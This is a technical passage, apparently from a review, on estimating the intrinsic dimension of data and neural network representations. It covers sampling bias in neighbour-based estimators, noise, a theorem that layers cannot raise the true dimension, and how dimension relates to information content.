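A short calculation gives the size of the shortfall. The points of a high-dimensional ball lie close to its surface, and so roughly on a sphere. The share of points within an angle $\theta$ of a given point grows like $\sin^{d-1}\theta$, and the corresponding distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$. Comparing how fast the two grow gives the dimension that a neighbour method would return:

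$$\hat d\approx d\cdot\frac{2c}{1+c},$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between a point and its nearest neighbour. When neighbours almost coincide, $c$ is close to 1 and the estimate is right. In high dimensions the nearest neighbour of a point is almost at a right angle to it, $c$ is close to 0, and the estimate falls far below $d$.

For the 2019 benchmark's 20-, 24- and 70-dimensional clouds of 2,500 points, the formula gives 16, 18.5 and 39, each within 7% of what the MLE and TwoNN returned. The same formula gives the following estimates for samples of 5,000 points, along with the sample size needed to come within 10% of the true dimension.

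| True ID | Estimate from 5,000 points (calculated) | Points needed to come within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 900 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 340,000 |
| 30 | 22 | 100 million |
| 50 | 32 | 9 trillion |
| 100 | 52 | $10^{25}$ |
| 1,000 | 200 | $10^{242}$ |

These figures are for noise-free points spread evenly through a ball, so they are close to a best case. In practice, a nearest-neighbour method on a few thousand points can measure dimensions up to about 10. At much higher dimensions, the estimate grows only as the square root of the true dimension.

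### Why "lower bound" does not make comparisons safe

Because the shortfall is well known, papers often describe the estimated ID as a lower bound on the true ID. Schulte and Rügamer object that lower bounds can be compared only if their bias is consistent. They argue that the bias is inconsistent, using a theorem about successive network layers that the next section covers.

Comparisons can also fail in another way. In the calculation above, true IDs of 50 and 100 are estimated as 32 and 52, so a doubling looks like an increase of about 60%. If the samples differ in size, even the order can change. A 100-dimensional ball would be estimated at about 47 from 1,000 points, and an 80-dimensional ball at about 53 from a million points.

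Calling an ID estimate a lower bound is also wrong for many real datasets. Undersampling lowers the estimate, but curvature and noise raise it. Levina and Bickel's estimate for a video of a rotating hand was 3.1, even though the video is one-dimensional. Without knowing which error is larger, a reader cannot tell whether the true ID is above or below the estimate.

### Using all the distances

Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, avoided the shortage of close pairs by using pairs at all distances. Their estimator, the full correlation integral (FCI), centres the data and scales every point to length 1, as FisherS does. It then computes the share of pairs within a distance $r$ for every $r$. For points spread uniformly on a sphere, this share follows a known S-shaped curve that is steeper in higher dimensions. The estimator finds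 the dimension whose curve fits best and adds 1, because scaling the points to the same length removes one dimension.

On cubes placed flat in a larger space, the method's average error was about 1% with only 100 points, for dimensions from 5 to 1,000. It worked even with fewer points than dimensions because the cosines between random directions in $d$ dimensions vary around zero with a variance of $1/d$. The two points in a pair don't need to be close to each other, so a hundred points give 4,950 usable pairs, enough to measure the variance to within about 2%.

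Erba and colleagues assume that the data look the same in every direction, and they expect the global FCI to fail on strongly curved sets. The loop in sixteen coordinates is such a set. The cosines between its points have a variance of exactly 1/16, the same as for points spread over a sphere in sixteen dimensions, so a fit to the whole range of distances should give a value far above the loop's dimension of 1. The global FCI is therefore closer to a linear measure than to the ID defined in the first section.

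For curved data, Erba and colleagues apply the FCI to the neighbourhood of one point at a time, shrinking the neighbourhood until the estimate levels off. The FCI needs few points, so the neighbourhoods can be small. On 2,000 points from a rolled-up sheet, the estimate levelled off at 2 for a neighbourhood in the flatter outer part but was too high for one in the tightly wound centre. On 10,000 points from a strongly curved 6-dimensional set in 12 coordinates, the local estimates ranged from about 6 to about 12. They suggest taking the smallest value, but say that this needs more careful analysis.

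### The largest value FisherS can return

FisherS also uses pairs from the whole sample, but only those at small angles, so it runs out of usable pairs at some dimension. The limit follows from its formula. The smallest possible inseparability probability above zero comes from a single inseparable pair. Each of the two points then has one inseparable partner among $N-1$ others, and the average over all points is

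$$\bar p=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\approx\frac{2}{N^2}.$$

The lowest margin that scikit-dimension tries by default is $\alpha=0.6$. Putting both values into the formula from the third section gives the largest dimension that the program can return:

$$\hat n_{\max}=\frac{W(0.077\,N^4)}{0.446}.$$

| Points | Largest FisherS estimate at default margins |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 |
| 2,500 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 69 |
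| 100,000 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 109 |

Ten times as many points raise the highest dimension that can be estimated by only about 20. An embedding that spread over 512 directions would need about $5\times10^{25}$ points. If the data have so many dimensions that no pair has a cosine above 0.6, no margin is usable and the code returns no estimate.

Albergante and colleagues estimated a dimension of 68.7 for a 70-dimensional cube from 2,500 points. This is above the ceiling of 57, so the benchmark must have used margins below 0.6. The closest pair in such a sample typically has a cosine of only about 0.55, so there would usually be no inseparable pairs at the default settings.

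Close to the ceiling, the estimate depends on very few pairs, but it changes fairly little when their number does. With 10,000 points, one inseparable pair gives an estimate of 69 and four pairs give 63. Rao and colleagues' value of 75.7 for a GeoCLIP encoder with added high-frequency waves is also close to the ceiling. If they used 100,000 points and the default margins, about 22 pairs out of five billion determined it.

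As points become scarce, FisherS stays roughly right on evenly filled data until it stops returning a value. The neighbour methods, TwoNN and the MLE, always return a number, but the reader can't tell from it how large the error is.

### More points can make the estimate worse

A larger sample helps only as long as the neighbours are farther apart than the noise. In the loop example from the second section, TwoNN worked with 100 points but failed with 1,000. In embeddings, noise can mean any small variation the analyst does not want to count, such as differences in image compression.

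A rough rule gives the sample size at which noise takes over. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ coordinates puts two copies of the same point about $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ apart. Neighbours in a $d$-dimensional set of radius $R$ are about $RN^{-1/d}$ apart. The two distances are equal at

$$N^*\approx\left(\frac{R}{\sigma\sqrt{2D}}\right)^d.$$

If the data has 512 coordinates and the noise in each is a thousandth of the radius, $N^*$ is about 1,000 for a surface, 30 million for a five-dimensional set and $10^{15}$ for a ten-dimensional set. So noise is mainly a problem when the dimension is low, while undersampling is the main problem when it is high.

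Collecting more data does not solve the noise problem. Block and colleagues point out that if noise thickens the manifold even slightly, any consistent estimator (one that approaches the true ID as the sample grows) must eventually return the full ambient dimension, which is 16 for the noisy loop.

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) planned to track the intrinsic dimension (ID) of representations learned by networks with built-in rotational symmetry. Adly first tested the estimators on spheres of known dimension, using 500 points in 32 coordinates with noise of 0.05. TwoNN returned 18.7 for a true dimension of 1, and its estimates were too high by factors of about 2 to 18 across true dimensions from 1 to 8. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so the study drew no conclusions from its ID measurements.

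Noise explains the failure better than the causes Adly gives, which are the small sample, curvature at the scale of the neighbours and the high ambient dimension. If the one-dimensional case was a circle of radius 1, its 500 points were about 0.013 apart, and at that scale a circle is almost straight. Noise of 0.05 in each coordinate separates two points by about 0.4, thirty times the spacing. The noise therefore determined which of several dozen nearby points was a point's nearest neighbour. Calculating the neighbour distances for this case gives a TwoNN estimate of about 16, close to the 18.7 that Adly found. The number of coordinates matters because each one adds noise. A smaller sample would, if anything, have improved the estimate.

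The FCI is more tolerant of small amounts of noise. Erba and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a 40-dimensional cube in 60-dimensional space. The estimated dimension stayed at 40 for a noise standard deviation up to about 0.1 and jumped to 60 above about 0.2.

### The participation ratio and its correction

Linear measures also depend on the sample, but the dependence is mild and easy to correct. Chun and colleagues studied the participation ratio of a table with $P$ rows (inputs) and $Q$ columns (units). In neuroscience both are samples, because an experiment can record only some of the cells in a brain region. If the true value is $\gamma$, the usual calculation gives approximately

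$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma.$$

When the true participation ratio is 50, the estimate from $P = 200$ inputs and $Q = 100$ units is about 29. All of a network's units are available, so the $1/Q$ term is not an error and only the number of inputs matters. The estimate can never exceed $P$. Coming within 5% of the true value takes about twenty times as many inputs as the participation ratio, so the number of inputs needed grows linearly with the dimension, not exponentially.

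The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. For centred embeddings of equal length, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine between two inputs. The usual calculation also pairs each input with itself. These self-pairs have a cosine of 1, so with $P$ inputs they add $1/P$ to the average. Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out self-pairs and every other term in which the same input or unit appears twice. Centring also makes each embedding depend on all the inputs, so the complete formula needs at least four different inputs. A small bias remains because the result is a ratio of two estimates, but Chun and colleagues found it negligible.

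They tested the correction on a Llama 3 language model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and the 4,096 numbers that the model computes for the last token of each sentence. As expected, correcting for the sampled inputs was enough, and correcting only for the units was no better than making no correction. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected value was much too low in every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them, but finer differences were visible only in the corrected value.

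With 48 inputs, the formula gives estimates of about 24, 32 and 39 for true values of 50, 100 and 200. The estimates keep the true order as long as every layer uses the same number of inputs, but the differences between them shrink. Comparing two models on different numbers of inputs is unreliable without the correction.

Chun and colleagues also built a local version, which gives weight only to points within a chosen radius and combines two noisy measurements of each input to cancel the noise. On simulated curved data with noise, it recovered the true local dimension at the smallest radius, where TwoNN's estimate was far too high. The method needs two measurements with independent noise, so it suits brain recordings better than networks, which compute the same embedding each time.

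### Plotting the estimate against sample size and scale

The simplest check is to recompute the estimate on random subsets of increasing size. Chun and colleagues describe this as a common workaround in neuroscience, where researchers look for the sample size at which the estimate levels off and sometimes extrapolate when it does not.

A flat curve of estimate against sample size can be misleading in high dimensions. By the formula above, a neighbour method applied to a 50-dimensional ball returns 32 from 5,000 points, 33 from 10,000 and 35 from 50,000. The curve looks flat over one doubling, although the estimate is a third too low. The subsets should therefore span at least a factor of ten in size, with sample size on a logarithmic axis. The check also cannot detect errors unrelated to sampling, such as the FisherS value of 3.7 for the loop, which is the same for any large sample.

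Undersampling and noise both make the estimate rise with the sample size, so a plot of one against the other does not separate them. Comparing the distance to the nearest neighbour with the distance to a typical point does. In the 50-dimensional ball with 5,000 points, the nearest neighbour is about 70% as far away as a typical point. On Adly's noisy circle, it would be only about 25% as far away. *Takens-Theiler estimator*, a page of software documentation from the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems, recommends plotting the estimate against the length scale, with each value fitted over a doubling of the distance. A real dimension appears as a plateau, as it does in a plot against the number of neighbours.

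If there is no plateau, the remaining option is to calibrate, as Adly did, on synthetic data with the same number of points and coordinates and a plausible amount of noise. If the estimate for a 50-dimensional ball under those conditions is also 32, then an estimate of 32 for the embeddings is compatible with a true ID of 50.

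## Can the dimension grow from one layer to the next?

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer produces a vector for every input, so researchers can estimate the ID at every layer and plot the results as a curve. In most trained networks the curve rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, and several studies treat the peak, or the low point after it, as a stage in the network's processing. But Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true ID cannot rise in these networks, so the rise in the estimates must have another cause.

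### The rise and fall of the estimates

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each layer, they estimated the dimension separately for 500 images from each of the seven largest classes, then averaged the seven estimates. In the 13 networks of the VGG and ResNet families, the average rose to a peak of 100 to 120 about 20% to 40% of the way through the network, then fell steadily to about 10 at the output.

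This shape comes from training. In a VGG network with random weights, the estimate stayed flat from layer to layer. In a small network that had learned randomly shuffled labels for handwritten digits, it grew in the second half of the layers instead of falling. The peak heights are less reliable than the shape because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues treat every value above about 20 as a lower bound.

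Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found similar curves in transformers, the design behind current language models. They studied ESM-2 models, which had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and image GPT (iGPT) models, which had learned to predict the next pixel of an image. Larger models had higher peaks. In ESM-2, the estimated dimension then dropped to a long plateau before rising again near the output. The two larger iGPT models had a second, shallower peak.

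For language models, the main study is Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. It covers OPT, Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three text collections, split them into groups of 10,000, and used the vector of the last token, the only one that depends on the whole sequence. The estimated intrinsic dimension peaked between about layers 7 and 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT.

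| Study | Networks | Inputs per estimate | Estimator | Peak | Low point after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | 13 VGG and ResNet image classifiers | 500 images of one class | TwoNN | 100–120 | about 10 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2, three sizes | 25,299 proteins | TwoNN | 20, 25, 32 | 5–7 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | iGPT, three sizes | 90,000 images | TwoNN | 25, 28, 32 | about 22 |
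| Cheng and colleagues | five language models | 10,000 text sequences | Gride | of the order of 10 | lower, then a smaller second peak |

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the phase in which a language model first completes an abstract analysis of its input. Untrained models had no peak, and text with its words in random order produced a low estimate at every layer. They also trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. Within the peak, the classifiers roughly reached their best performance at detecting two swapped words or an implausible noun, but they got worse at recovering sentence length. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, an earlier peak was associated with better prediction of the next word (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the prediction error). The correlation between the peak's height and the prediction error was weaker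 and could be due to chance ($p=0.09$).

Valeriani and colleagues place the meaningful layers on the low plateau that follows the peak in intrinsic dimension. On the plateau, a share of about 0.8 of each protein's ten nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives, compared with 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In iGPT, neighbours were most likely to belong to the same image class at the layer where the estimated dimension was lowest.

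The two findings are compatible because a trained classifier can use a direction in which the vectors vary only slightly, while nearest neighbours depend mostly on the directions with large variation. Information may become available to a classifier at the peak and dominate the distances only in later layers. Cheng and colleagues partly attribute the discrepancy to this difference in method. Still, one study recommends the peak and the other the valley, so the curve's shape is not enough to decide which layer to use.

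### Why the true ID cannot rise

A map $f$ is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor $L$:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the vectors entering a layer, $\nu$ the distribution of the vectors leaving it, and $y=f(x)$. Every point within $\rho$ of $x$ lands within $L\rho$ of $y$. The ball around $y$ therefore holds at least as much of the distribution as the ball around $x$ did:

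$$\nu(B(y,L\rho))\ge\mu(B(x,\rho)).$$

Now take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$. This is negative once $\rho$ is small, so the inequality reverses:

$$\frac{\log\nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log(L\rho)}\le\frac{\log\mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log L+\log\rho}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log\rho$ goes to minus infinity, so the constant $\log L$ becomes negligible. The left side becomes the pointwise dimension at $y$ and the right side the pointwise dimension at $x$, so $d_\nu(y)\le d_\mu(x)$. The same argument applies to each layer in turn, so the ID can only stay the same or fall. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension.

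Continuity alone would not stop a layer from raising the dimension. A Hilbert curve maps a line segment continuously onto a whole square, so it increases the dimension from 1 to 2. It does this by stretching short distances by ever larger factors as they shrink, which a Lipschitz map cannot do.

Most components of a neural network are Lipschitz, including linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, normalisation, and the connections that add a layer's input to its output. Standard attention, the step in which a transformer mixes the vectors of different tokens, has no single $L$ that works for all inputs, but it has one for any bounded set of inputs. This is enough for the theorem, since the proof uses only small balls.

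Schulte and Rügamer also list discontinuous operations, such as a gate that passes on only the $k$ largest values. Such gates probably don't let the dimension grow either. A small enough ball around any point off the boundary between two choices lies entirely on one side, where the gate acts as a fixed linear map.

Pooling classes with different dimensions does not fully explain the rise. The estimates for single ImageNet classes also rose in the early layers of all the convolutional networks that Schulte and Rügamer checked, even though the theorem applies to each class separately and so the true ID of each class cannot rise. The theorem also limits the true ID of the location encoders to 2, because their input is longitude and latitude.

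The theorem allows the ID to fall from one layer to the next, but it does not show that the observed falls are real. A map that stretches or shrinks distances by no more than fixed factors leaves the ID exactly unchanged. A layer can squeeze a direction to a thousandth of its width without removing a degree of freedom, yet this would lower most estimates of the ID.

### The true ID of a language model's representations is zero

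Language models don't need the theorem, because the true ID is zero in their hidden layers as well as for their token embeddings. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens, so someone with unlimited time could list all possible prompts one after another, and every prompt that can occur has some positive probability $c$. Any ball around its vector contains at least the share $c$, however small the radius $r$. Therefore

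$$0\le\frac{\log\mu(B(y,r))}{\log r}\le\frac{\log c}{\log r}\to 0.$$

This holds in every layer of every language model, trained or not, but it depends on radii smaller than any experiment reaches. There are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a typical study uses 10,000 of them. If a prompt had a probability of $10^{-30}$, the bound $\log c/\log r$ would still be 3 at a radius of $10^{-10}$. The result shows that the strict definition is unsuitable for text, but it leaves open whether a finite-scale dimension could be useful.

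Schulte and Rügamer exempt images, arguing that light varies continuously and that rounding it to pixel values is a technical approximation, whereas nothing lies halfway between two words. Stored images are also finite in number, so the exemption rests on a judgement about what the data represent.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, examined token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for individual tokens before its first layer. For each token, they counted how many others lie within a radius $r$, using radii large enough to contain neighbours, and plotted the count against $r$ on logarithmic axes. On a manifold that bends gently, the slope should be the same at every radius in the tested range. They also tested a looser model, a fibre bundle, in which each point of a low-dimensional shape carries extra dimensions of small extent.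 In this model, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Rejections of a fibre bundle | Median slope, smaller radius | Median slope, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

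The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for all four models, with very small p-values after correction for the number of tests. However, the rejections occur at only about one token in a thousand, and a failure to reject is uninformative. The test also needs a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend, which Robinson and colleagues set by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. The results don't rule out a manifold that bends more sharply.

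They treat the variation in slope from token to token as further evidence against a single manifold. In GPT-2, the middle half of the small-radius slopes ranges from 20 to 531. Some of this variation is probably estimation error, since 50,000 points are far too few to measure a dimension in the hundreds. The 4,096 for Llemma is its number of coordinates and looks like an upper limit.

In GPT-2, the median slope drops from 389 to 14 between the two radii. This drop is more useful for interpreting the layer curves because it means the same set of vectors has no single dimension to track, even before the first layer changes it.

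### What the estimates respond to

Schulte and Rügamer showed that the curves cannot be tracking the true ID, then looked for what drives them. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama, Mistral and Pythia and estimated the ID with Gride at six scales. They repeated the analysis on convolutional networks and vision transformers.

The immediate cause was that, in the early layers of the language models, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th. When near and far distances grow by the same amount, their ratio moves towards 1, and every neighbour method gives a high dimension when that ratio is near 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are 1.0 and 1.1 away, the corresponding TwoNN value is 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances raises it to 20.5. In later layers the far distances grew slightly faster than the near ones, so the estimates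 fell a little.

In the language models, the vectors get longer from layer to layer, and their average length follows almost the same curve as the growing neighbour distances. But longer vectors can't fully explain the rising estimates, because multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves all the distance ratios unchanged. In the convolutional networks, the estimates rose even though the vectors mostly got shorter.

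The number of coordinates cannot explain changes in the estimates between layers of the three language models, because it is 4,096 in every layer. In the convolutional networks, it followed a different curve from the estimates. The average cosine similarity between vectors does not explain the changes either, since it stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. This is limited evidence, though, because the average cosine mostly reflects how far the cloud of vectors is from the origin, and the cloud can spread into new directions without changing it.

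The entropy of the eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank of the covariance matrix, matched the Gride estimate most closely. It rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the estimate. The match also appeared in the vision models. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the curves mostly reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

Their evidence is that two curves look similar, and this fits poorly with an earlier result. Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in VGG-16. The count changed across layers in about the same way in trained and untrained versions, while the TwoNN estimate rose and fell only in the trained one. The count depends heavily on many small eigenvalues, while the entropy gives more weight to the large ones, so the two measures may disagree. Computing the entropy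 in untrained networks or on shuffled text would be an easy test.

### A thin strip stretched into a square

A small example shows how an estimate can rise when the true ID does not, and why the entropy rises with it. Points are spread evenly over a flat strip of length 1 and width 0.001, and a layer multiplies the width by 1,000, which turns the strip into a square. The map is linear, with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. The true ID is 2 before and after, since a point can always move in two directions. The following values are calculated, not measured in an experiment.

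| | Strip, 1 by 0.001 | Square, 1 by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True ID | 2 | 2 |
| TwoNN, 100 points | about 1.1 | about 2 |
| TwoNN, 100,000 points | about 2 | about 2 |
| Effective rank of the covariance matrix | 1.00001 | 2 |

With 100 points, neighbours on the strip are typically about 0.005 apart, several times its width, so the strip looks like a line. After the stretch, the second direction contributes as much to the distances as the first, and the estimate doubles from about 1 to about 2. With far more than 1,000 points, neighbours would be closer together than the strip's width, and TwoNN would have returned about 2 even before the stretch.

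Real embeddings usually can't be sampled densely enough to detect the thin direction before the stretch. If the shape had five sides of length 1 and a sixth of 0.001, it would take about $10^{15}$ points to bring the neighbours within 0.001 of each other. Any realistic sample would give an estimated ID of about 5 before the stretch and 6 after it. The rise is then a real change in the representation, because a direction that was too thin to affect the distances between sampled points now affects them. But the change is at the scale of the sample, and the ID as defined by the limit stays the same.

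The theorem's proof does not capture this change because it lets the radius shrink to zero, and in that limit stretching by a factor of 1,000 has no effect on the dimension. But an estimate from a finite sample has a smallest usable radius, and stretching can move the data's extent along a direction from below that radius to above it. Squeezing the square back into a strip would likewise lower the estimate from 2 to 1 without removing a dimension. A fall in the estimate in later layers is therefore no safer to interpret than a rise in early ones.

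*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) also points out, in an appendix, that multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large enough factor makes the measured dimension 1. In its experiments on artificial data built from nested parts, the estimated dimension fell at every layer. So the initial rise is not universal and depends on the shape of the input data.

Ansuini and colleagues had already made a version of the strip with real images. They added a random brightness to each image of a handwritten digit, the same for all its pixels, which stretched the dataset along one direction. The estimated ID of the images dropped from about 13 to about 3. The true ID cannot have dropped, because adding an independent source of variation removes no degrees of freedom.

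A small network trained on the digits had no early rise in its curve without the extra brightness. With it, the network still classified about 98% of the digits correctly, and its curve rose and fell like those of the large networks. Ansuini and colleagues infer that early layers remove strong but irrelevant variation, such as brightness and contrast, which reveals the fainter directions. This explanation does not require the true ID to increase and is consistent with the theorem, which appeared seven years later.

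### Replies from researchers who use the curves

Most researchers who still use layer curves accept the theorem and now interpret the curves differently. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) cites the theorem and uses the curves to study the geometry of representations and the behaviour of estimators. On four pretrained image networks, TwoNN, the MLE and the paper's own method gave curves that rose and fell alike. This agreement is modest support for the curves' shape, since all three methods rely on ratios of neighbour distances.

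Their method builds on DANCo, which compares the distances and angles among neighbours with those in simulated balls of every candidate dimension. One version matches both the average angle and the spread of the angles, and a looser one matches only the spread. At the peak, the stricter version's estimates were 100 to 214 dimensions lower. In a simulation with a true dimension of 70, whose points varied widely in distance from the centre, the stricter version estimated 22.8 and the looser one 66.7. After a correction for those distances, the stricter estimate rose to 71.9. The height of a peak can therefore depend on how much the vectors in a layer differ in length and on how the estimator handles those differences.

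Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) offer a more direct defence in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They cite Schulte and Rügamer's result without disputing it, and ask how the estimates depend on the words in the sample. Baroni and Macocco also co-wrote the 2024 study of the abstraction phase.

Osman and colleagues collected sets of 10,000 passages that each end in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Vectors for the same noun in different passages lie close together, so each noun forms a cluster. With 100 nouns, each noun has 100 passages, so an estimator that uses 64 neighbours stays almost entirely inside one noun's cluster and measures how context changes that noun's vector. With 512 neighbours, it mostly measures how different nouns are arranged. The switch should begin when the number of neighbours $k$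 equals the number of passages per noun, and it did in all eight models they tested.

Changing the sample of words can reverse a comparison of estimated intrinsic dimension (ID). In ordinary text, nouns had a much higher estimated ID than prepositions in nearly every layer of the model Qwen3-8B, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

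The central peak appeared both inside and across clusters, at all six values of $k$ from 16 to 512. Osman and colleagues conclude that it is a genuine property of how models organise their representations. The consistency across $k$ is limited evidence for this, because in a 15-dimensional set a 32-fold increase in $k$ widens the neighbourhood by only 26%. The agreement between single-word and many-word neighbourhoods is better evidence of a real change at the scale of the sample. Such a change is compatible with the theorem.

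They also found a second, sharper peak in the last layers, but only when $k$ was close to the number of passages per noun. They attribute it to the switch, because same-word clusters loosen near the output and the neighbourhoods start to include other words. Cheng and colleagues reported a late second peak without explaining it, and it may have a similar origin. They did not control which word ended each sequence, so a common word like "the" probably ended several hundred of every 10,000 sequences and a rare word only one. The main peak is harder to explain this way, because their shuffled text had the same word frequencies but its estimated dimension stayed low in every layer.

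## Does a higher dimension mean that an embedding holds more information?

A higher intrinsic dimension (ID) does not by itself mean more information. The ID measures how fast the number of bits an embedding holds grows as it is read more precisely, so a two-dimensional embedding read at high precision can hold more bits than an eight-dimensional one read at low precision.

Many users of the measure assume that a higher dimension means more information. Gong and colleagues, for example, support their linear relation between ID and Shannon entropy with a 1990 paper by Theiler on fractal dimension and a 2004 paper by Costa and Hero. The relation holds only between sets with the same spread at the same precision. Costa and Hero's own tree method estimates the two quantities separately, taking the dimension from the slope of the fitted line and the entropy from its height.

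### Bits at a given precision

A continuous variable has infinite entropy, as *Double variational principle for mean dimensions with sub-additive potentials* (2020) notes, because writing out its exact value would take infinitely many digits. The number of bits becomes finite only if some error is acceptable. Suppose the points spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and an error of about $\varepsilon$ does no harm. A grid with spacing $\varepsilon$ cuts the cube into $\varepsilon^{-d}$ equally likely cells, so naming a point's cell takes $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. For other smooth distributions the number is approximately

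$$H_\varepsilon\approx d\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on how widely and evenly the points spread.

Rényi turned this relation into a definition of dimension. Let $[X]_m$ be the variable $X$ rounded to multiples of $1/m$. The information dimension, in the notation of *On the Information Dimension of Multivariate Gaussian Processes* (2017), is

$$d(X)=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{H([X]_m)}{\log m}.$$

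Dividing by $\log m$ makes the constant vanish in the limit. On a smooth manifold, the information dimension equals the ID. Where the pointwise dimension varies, the information dimension is its average over the points, so the sheet and curve from the first section, with half the points on each, have an information dimension of 1.5.

A cleverer code than rounding would not change the rate. The rate–distortion function $R(D)$, as *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) defines it, is the least mutual information that a reconstruction can share with $X$ while keeping the mean squared error at or below $D$. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Rate-Distortion Dimension of Stochastic Processes* (Rezagah, Jalali and colleagues, 2016) defines a dimension as twice the limit of $R(D)/\log(1/D)$ as $D$ goes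 to zero. The factor of two is there because an error of $\varepsilon$ means $D=\varepsilon^2$. Kawabata and Dembo proved in 1994 that this dimension equals Rényi's.

With the constant set to zero, the formula gives the following numbers of bits.

| Dimension | At $\varepsilon=1/4$ | At $\varepsilon=1/1024$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 16 | 80 |

Two dimensions at the finer precision hold 20 bits, and eight at the coarser one hold 16. At equal precision the eight-dimensional set holds more, but only because both constants are zero. A square with sides of 16 holds 14 bits at a precision of 1/8, while an eight-dimensional cube with sides of 1/4 holds 8. Both hold 16 bits at 1/16, and at 1/32 the cube holds 24 and the square 18. *Double variational principle for mean dimension* (2019) gives a similar lower bound, $s\log(1/\varepsilon)-C(s+1)$ for a set of dimension $s$. The amount subtracted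 grows with the dimension, so the bound is larger for the higher-dimensional set only at fine precision.

The precision that matters for an embedding is probably how finely the model that uses it can distinguish its values. A 32-bit number format allows far finer distinctions than a small classifier can learn from a few thousand examples.

### Folds add bits but not dimensions

The loop in sixteen coordinates shows how much the constant can matter. The loop is about 90 units long, and a flat circle of the same radius is about 18. At a precision of 0.1, the loop has roughly 900 distinguishable positions and the circle 180, or 9.8 bits against 7.5. The difference stays at 2.3 bits at every finer precision, although both curves have an ID of 1.

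FisherS responds to this difference, which is an error in a measure of ID but may be useful for comparing information. If every point has about the same share of close neighbours, locating a point to within the angle set by the margin takes about $-\log_2\bar p$ bits, where $\bar p$ is the inseparability probability. For the untrained spherical harmonics of the location encoders, this gives 8.6 bits with 10 harmonic degrees and 12.6 bits with 40. The four extra bits mean that the distinguishable area is one sixteenth the size. Both sets have a true ID of 2, but their FisherS values, 6.7 and 10.2, correctly rank them by bits at a coarse tolerance.

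### A network cannot add information about its input

Processing cannot create information. If $Y$ is a label, $X$ the input and $R$ the embedding that a network computes from $X$, then

$$I(Y;R)\le I(Y;X).$$

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) derives this inequality as part of a longer chain, in which training can at best make the two sides equal. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) apply the same inequality layer by layer and add that an invertible transformation of a layer leaves its mutual information unchanged. Yet the estimated ID of image classifiers rises to 100 or more in the early layers, and this increase does not add information about the photograph.

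An embedding can also hold all the relevant information in few dimensions. For a yes-or-no label, the probability of "yes" given the input is a single number that contains all the input's information about the label. An embedding with an ID of 1 can therefore reach the upper limit in the inequality, while one with an ID of 50 can fall short of it. In a language model, the hidden vectors of 20-token prompts have a true ID of zero, but a vector that identifies its prompt exactly can hold up to 312 bits, since each token is one of about 50,000.

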